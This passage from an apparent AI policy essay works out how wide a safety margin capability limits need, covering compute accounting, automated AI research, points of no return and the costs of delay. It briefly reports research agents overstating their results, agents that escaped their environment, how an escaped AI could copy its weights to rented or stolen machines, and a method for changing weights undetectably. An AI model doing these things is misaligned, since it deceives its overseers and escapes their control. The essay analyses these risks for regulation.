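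Companies that train the same model in succession might still avoid the duties, which fall on a "frontier developer", defined as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computation on the model. On the plainest reading, a company that took over a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and added 2 × 10²⁵ would have made a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer.

SB 53 also requires a new public report when a company releases a "substantially modified" version of a model, but lets large developers define that term. A company that expects to release many small updates has a reason to define it narrowly. The law's rule on internal use is harder to avoid, because large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from that use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, however many changes they have made.

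An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, was much broader. According to a California State Assembly analysis, its definition of "post-training modification" included giving a model tools or data and combining it with other software. That covers most of the improvements in the first table, but it also counts any shop that connects a chatbot to its stock list as modifying the model.

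The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have inspectors check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, but it exempts runs below 10²² FLOP from approval and monitoring. Every example in that table is below this level. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that much better ways to fine-tune models, or to use computation when running them, could endanger the agreement with little warning, which is one reason they would also restrict research.

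### Counting everything

The obvious fix is to keep a running total of the computation used on a model and pass it on with the weights when they change hands. In the example of the five companies, the third would see that its work was about to take the total past 10²⁵ FLOP and would need permission to continue.

*How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, proposes accounts of this kind for models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies would first file good-faith estimates of total compute every quarter, and later attach cryptographic proof of the total to every output. The total for any output could not exceed 10²⁷ FLOP.

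Accounts like these depend on accurate entries, but the Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30%. A model reported at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have reached 10²⁵, so a limit needs a guard band for computation too, though a much smaller one than for capability.

Distillation is harder to account for. The Commission counts the computation that a teacher model uses to write private training examples, including any the developer throws away, but not the computation that trained the teacher. A small model could therefore learn from one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP without any of that computation counting toward its own total. Counting the teacher's training would fix this, but AI-written text is so common online that almost every new model would have to count some of the computation that trained almost every old one. The Commission leaves out publicly available synthetic data because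 developers may be unable to tell it from other text. A workable compromise might be to count the teacher's training only when a developer deliberately collects its answers for training.

None of this accounts for memory, tools or longer reasoning. To cover those, Aguirre proposes limiting the computation an AI system can use while running, with chips that stop working unless a regulator keeps renewing their licence. He would cap a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A copy of the 100-billion-weight model writing 50 tokens a second uses about 10¹³ FLOP per second, so the cap would allow ten million copies to work together. The cap might stop a runaway superintelligence, as he intends, but it would hardly limit a team of agents. Aguirre calls computation limits a blunt tool and says they are unlikely to prevent dangerous general AI unless they are quite low.

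A much lower cap would restrict popular services, which run many copies for unrelated users. The law could count each user's copies separately, but then a developer might disguise one large team as many small customers. To catch that, inspectors would have to look at what people were using the chips for. Scher and colleagues similarly avoid limits on use because these would be more invasive than limits on training. They add that such limits would become necessary once a model could cause a catastrophe in use or do a substantial part of AI research. This favors a wide margin, because if a ban takes effect early enough, inspectors can check a few large training runs instead of monitoring how everybody uses AI.

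### Freezing and re-testing

A law could instead forbid any change to the weights after a model has passed its tests. This would make the test results easier to trust. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, and that a model that keeps learning loses that certification.

Developers retrain models to correct faults as well as to add abilities, and freezing a model prevents both kinds of retraining. It doesn't prevent changes to the model's memory or tools. A freeze may also be difficult to check. *In-Cell Learning* describes a method for updating a model's weights while the released file stays the same. One step in the paper's argument is unresolved, but if the method works, an unchanged file won't prove that the running model is unchanged.

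Testing on fixed dates covers improvement from any source, if testers examine the whole system, including its memory and tools. This works well while everyone uses the same system, but continual learning could give every customer a different one. Suppose 10,000 copies of an assistant have each learned from a different employer, and ten of them have risen above the trigger level T. Testing 100 copies at random has only about a 10% chance of including one of the ten. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 2,600 tests. A rule that needs fewer tests would let copies collect experience separately but require the developer to combine it into a single new version and test that version before anyone used it. Customers would then wait weeks for improvements they could otherwise have had overnight.

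### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration can approve improvements to medical software in advance. The manufacturer submits a change control plan with the original application, setting out which changes it intends to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE. Changes that the provider specified and assessed beforehand don't trigger a new assessment if they stay within the limits set at the start. Providers can choose how broadly to describe those changes, so a regulator has to reject plans that would permit nearly anything.

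CERRE gives an example of how an approved change can still cause trouble. A hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and another to detect when patients get worse afterwards. The second system's alarms depend partly on the first's risk scores. An update covered by a plan makes the first system more accurate but slightly changes what its scores mean, so the second may work less well even though nobody has changed it. AI agents that work in teams could affect one another in the same way, and a plan that covers each agent separately would miss these effects.

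General-purpose models are a harder case than medical software. They have no single intended purpose, and CERRE notes that they generally lack an initial assessment to judge a change against. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can predict how far a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. Anyone who promised in a plan that training would make a system no more than 5% better at hacking would be guessing.

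In its plan, the developer could instead commit to running the same tests after every update, comparing the results with a fixed baseline and withdrawing any update that took the system past an agreed level. It could then make hundreds of small changes without asking permission or forecasting their effects. The tests would have to be quick and cheap, which rules out most of the week-long tasks on which the best systems now differ. The agreed level would therefore need a wider guard band than the one for the full test that a regulator might run every few months.

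## Automated AI research and other points of no return

A regulator who tests an AI system every few months is assuming that it won't improve much in between. That assumption is weakest when AI systems do the research that improves them. Past some level, the point of no return P, the authorities could fail to stop someone from reaching the superintelligence threshold S even if they acted at once. The British and American bills both restrict automated AI research, but whether such research leads to a point of no return, and how soon, is still in dispute.

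### Why the margin may start from P

Suppose a law sets its trigger level T just below S, and a company's newest system crosses T. If it takes 12 months to confirm the result, win in court and stop the company and its rivals, the ban works only if AI takes longer than that to get from T to S.

If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, they grow about tenfold in 12 months (3.3 doublings). The authorities therefore have to start a ban by the time the best system's horizon reaches a tenth of the horizon at S. That level is P.

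P is much lower if AI speeds up its own development. Suppose AI is ten doublings below S, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 20% less time than the one before. AI then reaches S in 16 months instead of 36. The authorities have to start after just over one doubling, when the best system's horizon is about 1/460 of the horizon at S.

P also depends on how quickly the authorities can stop AI development. If they could do so within a month, P would be less than two doublings below S, even with the same acceleration. A fast and well-rehearsed shutdown procedure could therefore replace a large part of the margin. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that institutions may not speed up when AI does, and that officials in a hurry may adopt restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce.

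### When research feeds on itself

The 20% in this example is an assumption. Whether progress would accelerate depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more, including more research. But each discovery tends to be harder to make than the last.

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *E* the total research effort that has gone into it so far. Suppose that doubling *E* yields *r* doublings of *A*, that AI does all the research, and that the number of chips is fixed. Twice the efficiency then means twice as much research per month:

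$$A\propto E^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}\propto A$$

To double *A*, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2 to the power 1/*r*, while the monthly effort only doubles. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the one before. If *r* is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is greater than 1, progress accelerates without any new chips, and if it is less than 1, progress slows down. Small differences in *r* matter a great deal, as these figures show for a first doubling of 4 months:

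| *r* | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 months | 19 months | 8 years |
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months | 40 months |
| 1.25 | 2.3 months | 1.1 months | 23 months |
| 2 | 1 month | 5 days | 13 months |

With *r* at 2, the formula predicts infinite efficiency within 14 months, so *r* would have to fall at some stage. A legislature would still want to know its current value. That is hard to measure because AI companies have been adding both chips and researchers all along, which obscures how much each contributed.

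Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. Each stage can be measured by how many times its output doubles when its input doubles once, and progress accelerates if the product of the three numbers is greater than 1. The simple condition on *r* assumes that the first two numbers are 1. Since reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed and the other two are somewhat stronger. He doesn't offer a number, and still concludes that it "could go either way".

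### Scarce computing power

Davidson's main doubt is about the second stage. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and more labour doesn't create more chips. Kwa (2026) cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

$$\text{research speed}=\text{labour}^{0.55}\times\text{computation}^{0.45}$$

With a fixed supply of chips, ten times the labour makes research only about 3.5 times as fast, because each doubling of labour counts as 0.55 of a doubling in total effort. *r* would therefore have to exceed 1.8, rather than 1, for progress to accelerate. But better software may make researchers smarter as well as more numerous. If each doubling of efficiency were worth two doublings of labour, *r* would need to exceed only about 0.9.

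Some economists think the bottleneck is tighter than this formula allows. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker may help but a tenth won't. Davidson argues that recent progress rules out the strongest version of this view, because AI research has roughly doubled in speed while the growth of computation has not. But computation may not be the limiting factor yet. Some improvements may also work only in larger models, so researchers couldn't find them without more chips.

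The margin may have to start from P even if the sceptics are right about *r*. Davidson expects that full automation would make AI progress two to three times faster without runaway feedback. If the doubling time before the speed-up is 3.6 months, the authorities' 12 months would then contain 7 to 10 doublings instead of 3.3.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on how far AI already speeds up AI research is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the review from 12 August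 to 29 October. They studied records of benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them and was not given the chance. Anthropic could decline individual requests. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computation between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

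Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are the estimates that Bot Mutiny reports:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
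| Other ways of analysing it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa points out, and leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions about task difficulty. METR said most of the alternative analyses fit the data about equally well. An unusually slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later pace look more impressive than it was. As for the lower figure of 1.4, Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

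METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and this guess is right, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help. So far AI mainly helps people do research. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

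*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding bears most directly on *r*, but outsiders can't check it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The company also withheld estimates of algorithmic progress and forecasts for future models, saying these details could help other developers go faster.

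That is a fair concern for anyone who wants AI to slow down, but the redactions leave legislators with METR's conclusions and little of the evidence. The full report might not settle the question either, since METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report. A legislature trying to locate P would have good reason to demand it, if it could keep the contents secret.

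### How much labour a doubled pace takes

Cotra estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress takes about ten times as much research labour, though she is very uncertain. She measures progress in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Since the growth of training computation hasn't sped up, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, research labour has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because ideas also run out faster at the new pace. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about 12 times, but they voted with emoji reactions in a chat program, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

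In July, Kwa used a reported increase in coding output to estimate the effect on research speed. Anthropic had reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, while warning that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. If coding is half of a researcher's job and the other half is no faster, eight times the code gives √8, or 2.8, times the research output. Greenblatt's formula converts that to 1.8 times the overall speed. Doubling the speed would take 3.5 times the output, rather than ten times.

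Cotra's larger figure is alarming because it suggests that AI already does much of the work. She argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the same figure also suggests that progress is very hard to speed up. If it took ten times the labour to double the pace, limited chips and harder problems must have offset most of the extra labour. The acceleration will compound only if AI adds labour faster than these constraints grow, and one year of data can't show that it will.

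### What agents can't yet do alone

AI systems do much worse when they have to conduct research without people. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. The agents had never seen the published method, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the published method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents overstated their results in their write-ups.

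In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and a separate budget for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The logs show poor judgment more than poor technique. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their AI budgets. They also sent drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

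These tests are small, covering one invention and two papers. The human graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the AI reviewers never recommended accepting either paper across dozens of rounds, so any bias among the human graders probably didn't decide the outcome. A second run on one of the papers, with a different model and scaffold, had nearly all the same problems.

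The results are compatible with METR's assessment because METR studied people working with AI, whereas Epoch AI and Kirgis and colleagues studied AI working alone. An agent that is good at engineering but bad at choosing problems can still save a great deal of time for a researcher who chooses well. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 matched in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. Fable 5, which managed 2% of the human method's gain by itself, therefore gave people a 1.8-fold speed-up over Opus 4.6, though on a single task with an easily measured goal.

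The failures are therefore evidence that AI cannot yet run the whole research loop. They are weaker evidence that P is far off, because progress could outpace the authorities while people still make the important decisions. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

### A point or another slope

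Automation also comes in small steps. Epoch AI has divided the work of AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far current systems automate each one on a scale from 0 to 5. The term "automated AI research" is therefore as vague as "superintelligence", and a law that forbids it also needs a numerical threshold.

Anthropic's threshold of a doubled pace of research shows how little the exact crossing matters. In August 2026 the company said in a public document that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, using figures from the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed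 the company's early-warning threshold.

"Automated AI research" is a vague term, but whether the feedback loop is strong enough to accelerate progress is a matter of fact, even if we can't observe it directly. Each further step in automation may also speed up research more than the last. Suppose that all research tasks are necessary and that AI does its share instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. If people still do half the work, research can be at most twice as fast as before. Going from 50% to 60% automation raises that limit only from 2 to 2.5 times the old speed, but going from 90% to 99% raises it from 10 to 100 times. A regulator who extrapolated from the first half of the process would badly underestimate the effect of automating the last tenth.

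Waiting for a clear rise in the pace of progress would also be dangerous. The acceleration at Anthropic seems to have begun around October 2025. More than a year later, reasonable analyses by evaluators with unusual access still put it anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Twelve months may therefore be too short to detect the danger, confirm it and stop development.

Chan and colleagues suggest measures that might change earlier, such as how researchers divide their time and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. They propose that governments set up confidential reporting for some of these measures, because companies may regard the figures as trade secrets. No single measure tracks automation perfectly, but a legislature could set T at a point where several of them still indicate much less than full automation.

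### Other steps that are hard to reverse

Automated research is physically reversible while it runs in data centres that the authorities can find and switch off. But switching them off wouldn't erase the methods already discovered, so a rival could resume the research from a more advanced point. To keep the option of stopping, a government would need to know when a company first uses a new model for research, which may be months before the company releases it. It would also need the legal power to halt that work quickly, and enough human experts to check what the AI had done.

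Releasing a model's weights publicly is harder to undo, but if the model needs a large cluster of specialised chips, governments can still work through the chips' owners to restrict who runs it. Governments lose that control once somebody distils the model into one that runs on ordinary computers. A developer can keep the decision reversible by offering the model only from its own servers until testers know what it can do and others have had time to strengthen their defences.

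A system might also sustain itself outside human control by copying its weights to rented or stolen computers and earning money to pay for them. The agents that escaped inside OpenAI in 2026 show that AI can leave the environment its developers put it in, but supporting itself outside is a further step. If an escaped agent still depends on a model on the company's servers, the company can stop it by cutting off access. If it has taken its own weights, people must find every copy, because even one left running can multiply again. Strong security around weights and checks by cloud companies on who rents their machines would make recovery more likely.

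Dependence on AI could become irreversible even if no AI escapes. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who no longer do hands-on work may lose the detailed understanding they need to spot errors. A hospital or an electricity company could similarly let its staff forget how to work without AI. People could still turn the systems off, but no government would accept the consequences. Keeping trained staff and regularly practising without AI would help, and if a practice day went badly, people would learn of the problem while they could still correct it.

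If each of these steps counted as a P, the margin would have to be measured from the lowest one, and T might fall below the capability of systems that are safe when others run them. Separate rules on publishing weights, securing them and keeping human staff would avoid that. Automated research is the strongest reason to lower the capability limit itself, because it is harder to separate from ordinary use. A model that writes a shop's software can also write the code for its own successor.

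## Adding up the margin

A legislature that wants a figure for the trigger level T can add up the separate allowances. It helps to count in doublings of the time horizon, since adding doublings multiplies the horizon. Measured down from the superintelligence threshold S, the margin is

$$\text{margin}=z\sigma+E+g\,(t_{\text{test}}+t_{\text{react}})+L$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the test's error, and *z* is chosen to keep the risk of passing a system truly at the limit as low as the law requires. *E* is the allowance for the elicitation gap, and *L* is the allowance for gains after release. *g* is the growth rate in doublings a month, and the two times are the months between tests and the months needed to react. The numbers below are illustrative.

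| Term | Assumption | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | σ of one doubling, 5% risk of a miss | 1.6 |
| Elicitation gap | Better tools would double the tested horizon | 1 |
| Growth | One doubling every four months, three months between tests and three to react | 1.5 |
| Gains after release | Later techniques double the horizon again | 1 |
| Total | | 5.1 |

The total is a factor of about 34. If control failed at a horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, T would be about 58 hours.

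The growth figure has the best evidence. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the doubling time at about 4.3 months, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 5.1, and METR's latest figure is 3.6 months. The measurement term depends on how well the test suits the models. METR's larger task set, adopted in January 2026, cut the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. That would reduce the margin needed by about 0.8 doublings, but the next model scored so near the top of the test that its interval was wide again. The figures for *E* and *L* are little better than guesses. The choice of *z* is a decision about acceptable risk, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make it.

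The sum also assumes that a doubling means the same thing all along the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, so we can rank models but can't say how much better one is than another. Nguyen and Fithian found that some doublings in METR's data are much easier than others, so tools that double a ten-minute horizon may fall far short of doubling a ten-hour one. The allowance for elicitation should therefore be based on tasks about as long as those at T, though testers have the fewest tasks of that length.

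### When progress speeds up

Suppose the pace doubles, so that horizons double every two months. The growth term rises from 1.5 to 3 and the margin to 6.6 doublings, a factor of about 97. Even with this wider margin, AI gets from T to S in about 13 months, down from about 20 at the old pace.

We calculated the growth term to cover six months at any pace. The other 3.6 doublings lasted 14 months at the old pace and last 7 at the new one. If the legislature left T where it was, the margin of 5.1 doublings would now last only ten months.

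METR found that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, so this case is more than hypothetical. But faster research at one company doesn't necessarily halve the doubling time of every skill. Epoch AI found that progress had recently accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warned that other skills may not have sped up as much. A law with separate limits for hacking and for manipulating people would need a growth rate for each.

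### Counting the same gain twice

The elicitation gap and later gains are easy to confuse. Suppose a model shows a horizon of 10 hours at release, the best tools of the day would have given it 20, and new techniques bring it to 40 two years later. The elicitation gap is one doubling and the later gains are another. Someone who measures later gains from the original score will count two doublings, then add one for elicitation, for a total of three. To avoid counting the elicitation gap twice, techniques that existed when the testers did their work should count toward *E*, and only newer ones toward *L*.

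The growth term also overlaps with *L*, the term for later gains. The growth term already covers every improvement during the six months before the authorities can act, including new tools for old models, so *L* should cover only gains made after those six months.

A third overlap involves the point of no return P, which already allows for the authorities' reaction time. A margin measured down from P should therefore include the time between tests but not the reaction time. In the worked example, this removes 0.75 doublings from the growth term and brings the margin to 4.4.

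### Why stacked worst cases overshoot

The figure of 5.1 treats everything except measurement error as known exactly. Suppose instead that the other three allowances are best guesses, each with a standard deviation of half a doubling. For growth, that is about right. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the best horizon at the end of the year, with her 20th percentile at 15 hours and her 80th at 40. On a bell curve in doublings, that is a standard deviation of about 0.8 over a year, or 0.4 over six months. (By November the best models were at about a working week, the top of her range.)

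Best guesses add up in the ordinary way, because the elicitation gap and the growth both have to fit inside the margin. The errors in those guesses are different. If they are independent, one will often be too high while another is too low, and their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. NIST, the American standards agency, gives this as the usual method, with a correction where errors are related. Here it gives

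$$1+1.5+1+1.64\sqrt{1^2+0.5^2+0.5^2+0.5^2}\approx 5.7$$

A cautious official might add up the pessimistic figures for each term, which gives 7.6 doublings. The official meant to accept a 5% risk, but if the errors are independent, the true risk is about 1 in 1,000, and the limit is nearly four times as strict as a 5% risk requires.

| How the errors combine | Margin (doublings) | Factor |
|---|---|---|
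| Only measurement error counts | 5.1 | 34 |
| All four errors are independent | 5.7 | 51 |
| Errors in *E* and *L* always go together | 6.0 | 63 |
| All four go together, or worst cases are added | 7.6 | 195 |

The overshoot grows with the number of terms. If five machine parts may each be 1 millimetre too long, the assembly could be 5 millimetres too long, but the square root of the sum of the squares is 2.2 millimetres. Wevolver's *Tolerance Stack Up Analysis* (2026) puts the typical reduction from using this method on a five-part chain at 40 to 60%. Splitting an allowance into more named parts and choosing a cautious value for each would therefore tighten a law without anyone deciding to.

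Independence is an optimistic assumption for AI, though. If a model makes unusually good use of long reasoning, that probably increases both its elicitation gap and its later gains. A mistake in the scale itself would shift everything at once. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time. The right figure is probably between 5.7 and 7.6.

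None of these methods accounts for an error in the theory behind the numbers. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954. Its designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel was inert, and more careful arithmetic with the same assumption would not have corrected their prediction.

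### Not knowing where P lies

In the earlier example of authorities who need 12 months to stop development, P lay 3.3 doublings below S if progress stayed steady, and almost 9 below it if each doubling took 20% less time than the last. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. Suppose we think it as likely as not that P lies between those two levels. On a bell curve, that is a standard deviation of about four doublings. Combined with the test's error of one doubling, and measured down from the best guess for P, the margin becomes

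$$1.64\sqrt{1^2+4^2}+1+0.75+1\approx 9.5$$

That is a factor of more than 700. With a known P, the same margin was 4.4 doublings, or a factor of about 21. A test with no measurement error would reduce the margin by only 0.2 doublings.

Forecasts of automated research suggest that four doublings is not an exaggeration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried to predict when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their methods gave central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. At one doubling every four months, that range alone spans about four doublings. The speed-up they now infer from METR's report also surprised them, since less than three months earlier even their most aggressive model had given it a chance of under 4%.

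The best way to shrink this term is to stop faster. If the authorities needed one month instead of twelve, P would lie 0.3 doublings below S with steady progress and 1.9 with the same acceleration, so the dispute about acceleration would matter much less. The margin below P would fall from 9.5 doublings to 5.3, and the best guess for P would rise by about five doublings. A government with a limited budget should probably fund a rehearsed shutdown before more precise tests. Even then, the calculation assumes a location for S, which is also a guess.

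### When T falls below systems already in use

The best models have a horizon of about a working week. With the 34-fold margin, they are already past T unless control fails at a horizon longer than 34 working weeks. With the 700-fold margin, they are past T unless the best guess for P is more than 14 years of one person's work. With that margin, someone who expects models to reach P in a year, after three more doublings, would have to put T at about 27 minutes, which is less than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR gives for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

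A government in that position can order a rollback. If T is 5 hours and the best systems are at 40, withdrawing everything above T restores three doublings, which took about a year to gain. But developers still know the methods and could retrain such models much faster than they first built them, so the rollback restores less than a year of safety. No one can withdraw published weights, and hospitals, schools and companies would lose tools they rely on. A rollback makes most sense if there is evidence that existing systems are slipping out of control, or that they have dangerous abilities that nobody has drawn out yet.

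Users lose less under a freeze at the present level, and the required margin is also smaller. If nobody builds anything more capable, the growth term is zero and the margin drops from 5.1 doublings to 3.6. Today's best systems then satisfy the formula if control fails only at a horizon above 12 working weeks, instead of 34. But the freeze must take effect at once. If it takes six months to pass and enforce, the best horizon will have grown to 113 hours by then, and the requirement will be back at 34 weeks.

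The remaining choice is to accept a thinner margin and inspect more closely. Every term in the formula except the location of the danger is something that money and effort can reduce:

| Term | Original (doublings) | With closer inspection | What has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 1.6 | 0.8 | A test with half the error |
| Elicitation gap | 1 | 0.5 | Testers fine-tune a copy of the model |
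| Growth | 1.5 | 0.5 | Monthly tests and one month to react |
| Gains after release | 1 | 0.5 | Weights stay on servers where the model can be withdrawn |
| Total | 5.1 | 2.3 | |

A margin of 2.3 doublings is a factor of 5, so today's best systems would be legal if control failed at a horizon above five working weeks. The inspection regime would be demanding, because one of METR's time-horizon evaluations takes at least one to two weeks and METR doesn't promise to cover every release. Its public chart has lacked results for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, among others. A law that relied on monthly tests would need an evaluator with the staff and the duty to test every system near the limit.

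Carlsmith favours roughly this kind of arrangement over a single pause after which the race resumes. Regulators would decide at each new level of capability whether the next one is safe enough. This approach suits someone who thinks the danger is well ahead and wants to watch for it, but it is less useful to someone who thinks P may be close. Better tests, better elicitation and control over the weights would reduce the margin only from 9.5 doublings to 7.9 if the standard deviation in P is four doublings. Someone with that view has better reason to support a freeze.

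### What each mistake costs

The case for a narrow margin is strongest when it counts the people who would die waiting. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a patient whose heart disease will be fatal without a risky operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. If it gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average instead of 40. Launching it would then raise average life expectancy as long as the risk *x* of killing everyone satisfied

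$$(1-x)\times 1400>40$$

which holds for any risk below 97%. The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the gain were only 20 years, the break-even risk would be a third.

Bostrom doesn't recommend launching at 97%. When he assumes that safety research lowers the risk over time, waiting is often better, but usually for less than ten years. For many settings of his model, the best plan is to move quickly to advanced AI and pause briefly just before full deployment, when researchers can study the real system. A wide margin instead means stopping early, well short of that point. Bostrom adds that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

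The gap between performance on benchmarks and on ordinary work is also a reason for a narrow margin. In Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal figures, the gap was about five doublings, as large as the whole margin in the worked example. A limit defined on benchmarks already includes a second margin if losing control would take the kind of skill that messy real projects need, but it may not if skill at breaking into computers would be enough.

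Bostrom considers only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work. Carlsmith calls ignoring them a glaring moral omission. Bostrom himself says his 2003 paper showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they lower the risk of extinction. Some people alive now also see their interests differently than he does. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, finds the case for hurrying abhorrent.

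Carlsmith offers a way to compare the two costs. About 0.75% of people die each year, so if safe superintelligence would end nearly all those deaths, a year's delay is worthwhile for people now alive when it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. We can apply this to the margin. At one doubling every four months, each extra doubling of margin stops progress four months sooner, and everything beyond it arrives four months later. The table shows what it costs to make the test stricter, for a system that is truly at the danger level:

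| Risk of a miss falls | Extra margin (doublings) | Delay | People who die during it | Fall in risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 5% to 1% | 0.7 | 2.7 months | 0.17% | 4 |
| From 1% to 0.1% | 0.8 | 3.1 months | 0.19% | 0.9 |
| From 0.1% to 0.01% | 0.6 | 2.5 months | 0.16% | 0.09 |

If a miss would kill everyone, tightening the rule to 0.1% saves more lives than the delay would lose, but tightening it further doesn't. If a miss would be fatal only one time in ten, the law should stop at 1%. So some allowance for measurement error is easy to justify even on an assumption that makes delay look very harmful, but an unlimited allowance is not. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would go further. Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of other existential catastrophes at about 0.1%, which makes each month of delay seven or eight times less harmful, and on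 that figure the last step in the table is also worthwhile.

If uncertainty about P brings the combined standard deviation to about four doublings, every step in the table requires four times as much delay. Going from 5% to 1% is still clearly worthwhile, since it lowers the risk by 4 percentage points while 0.7% of people are lost to the delay, but going from 1% to 0.1% is barely worthwhile. People who know least about where the danger lies need the widest margin, and each further reduction in risk requires the most delay for them.

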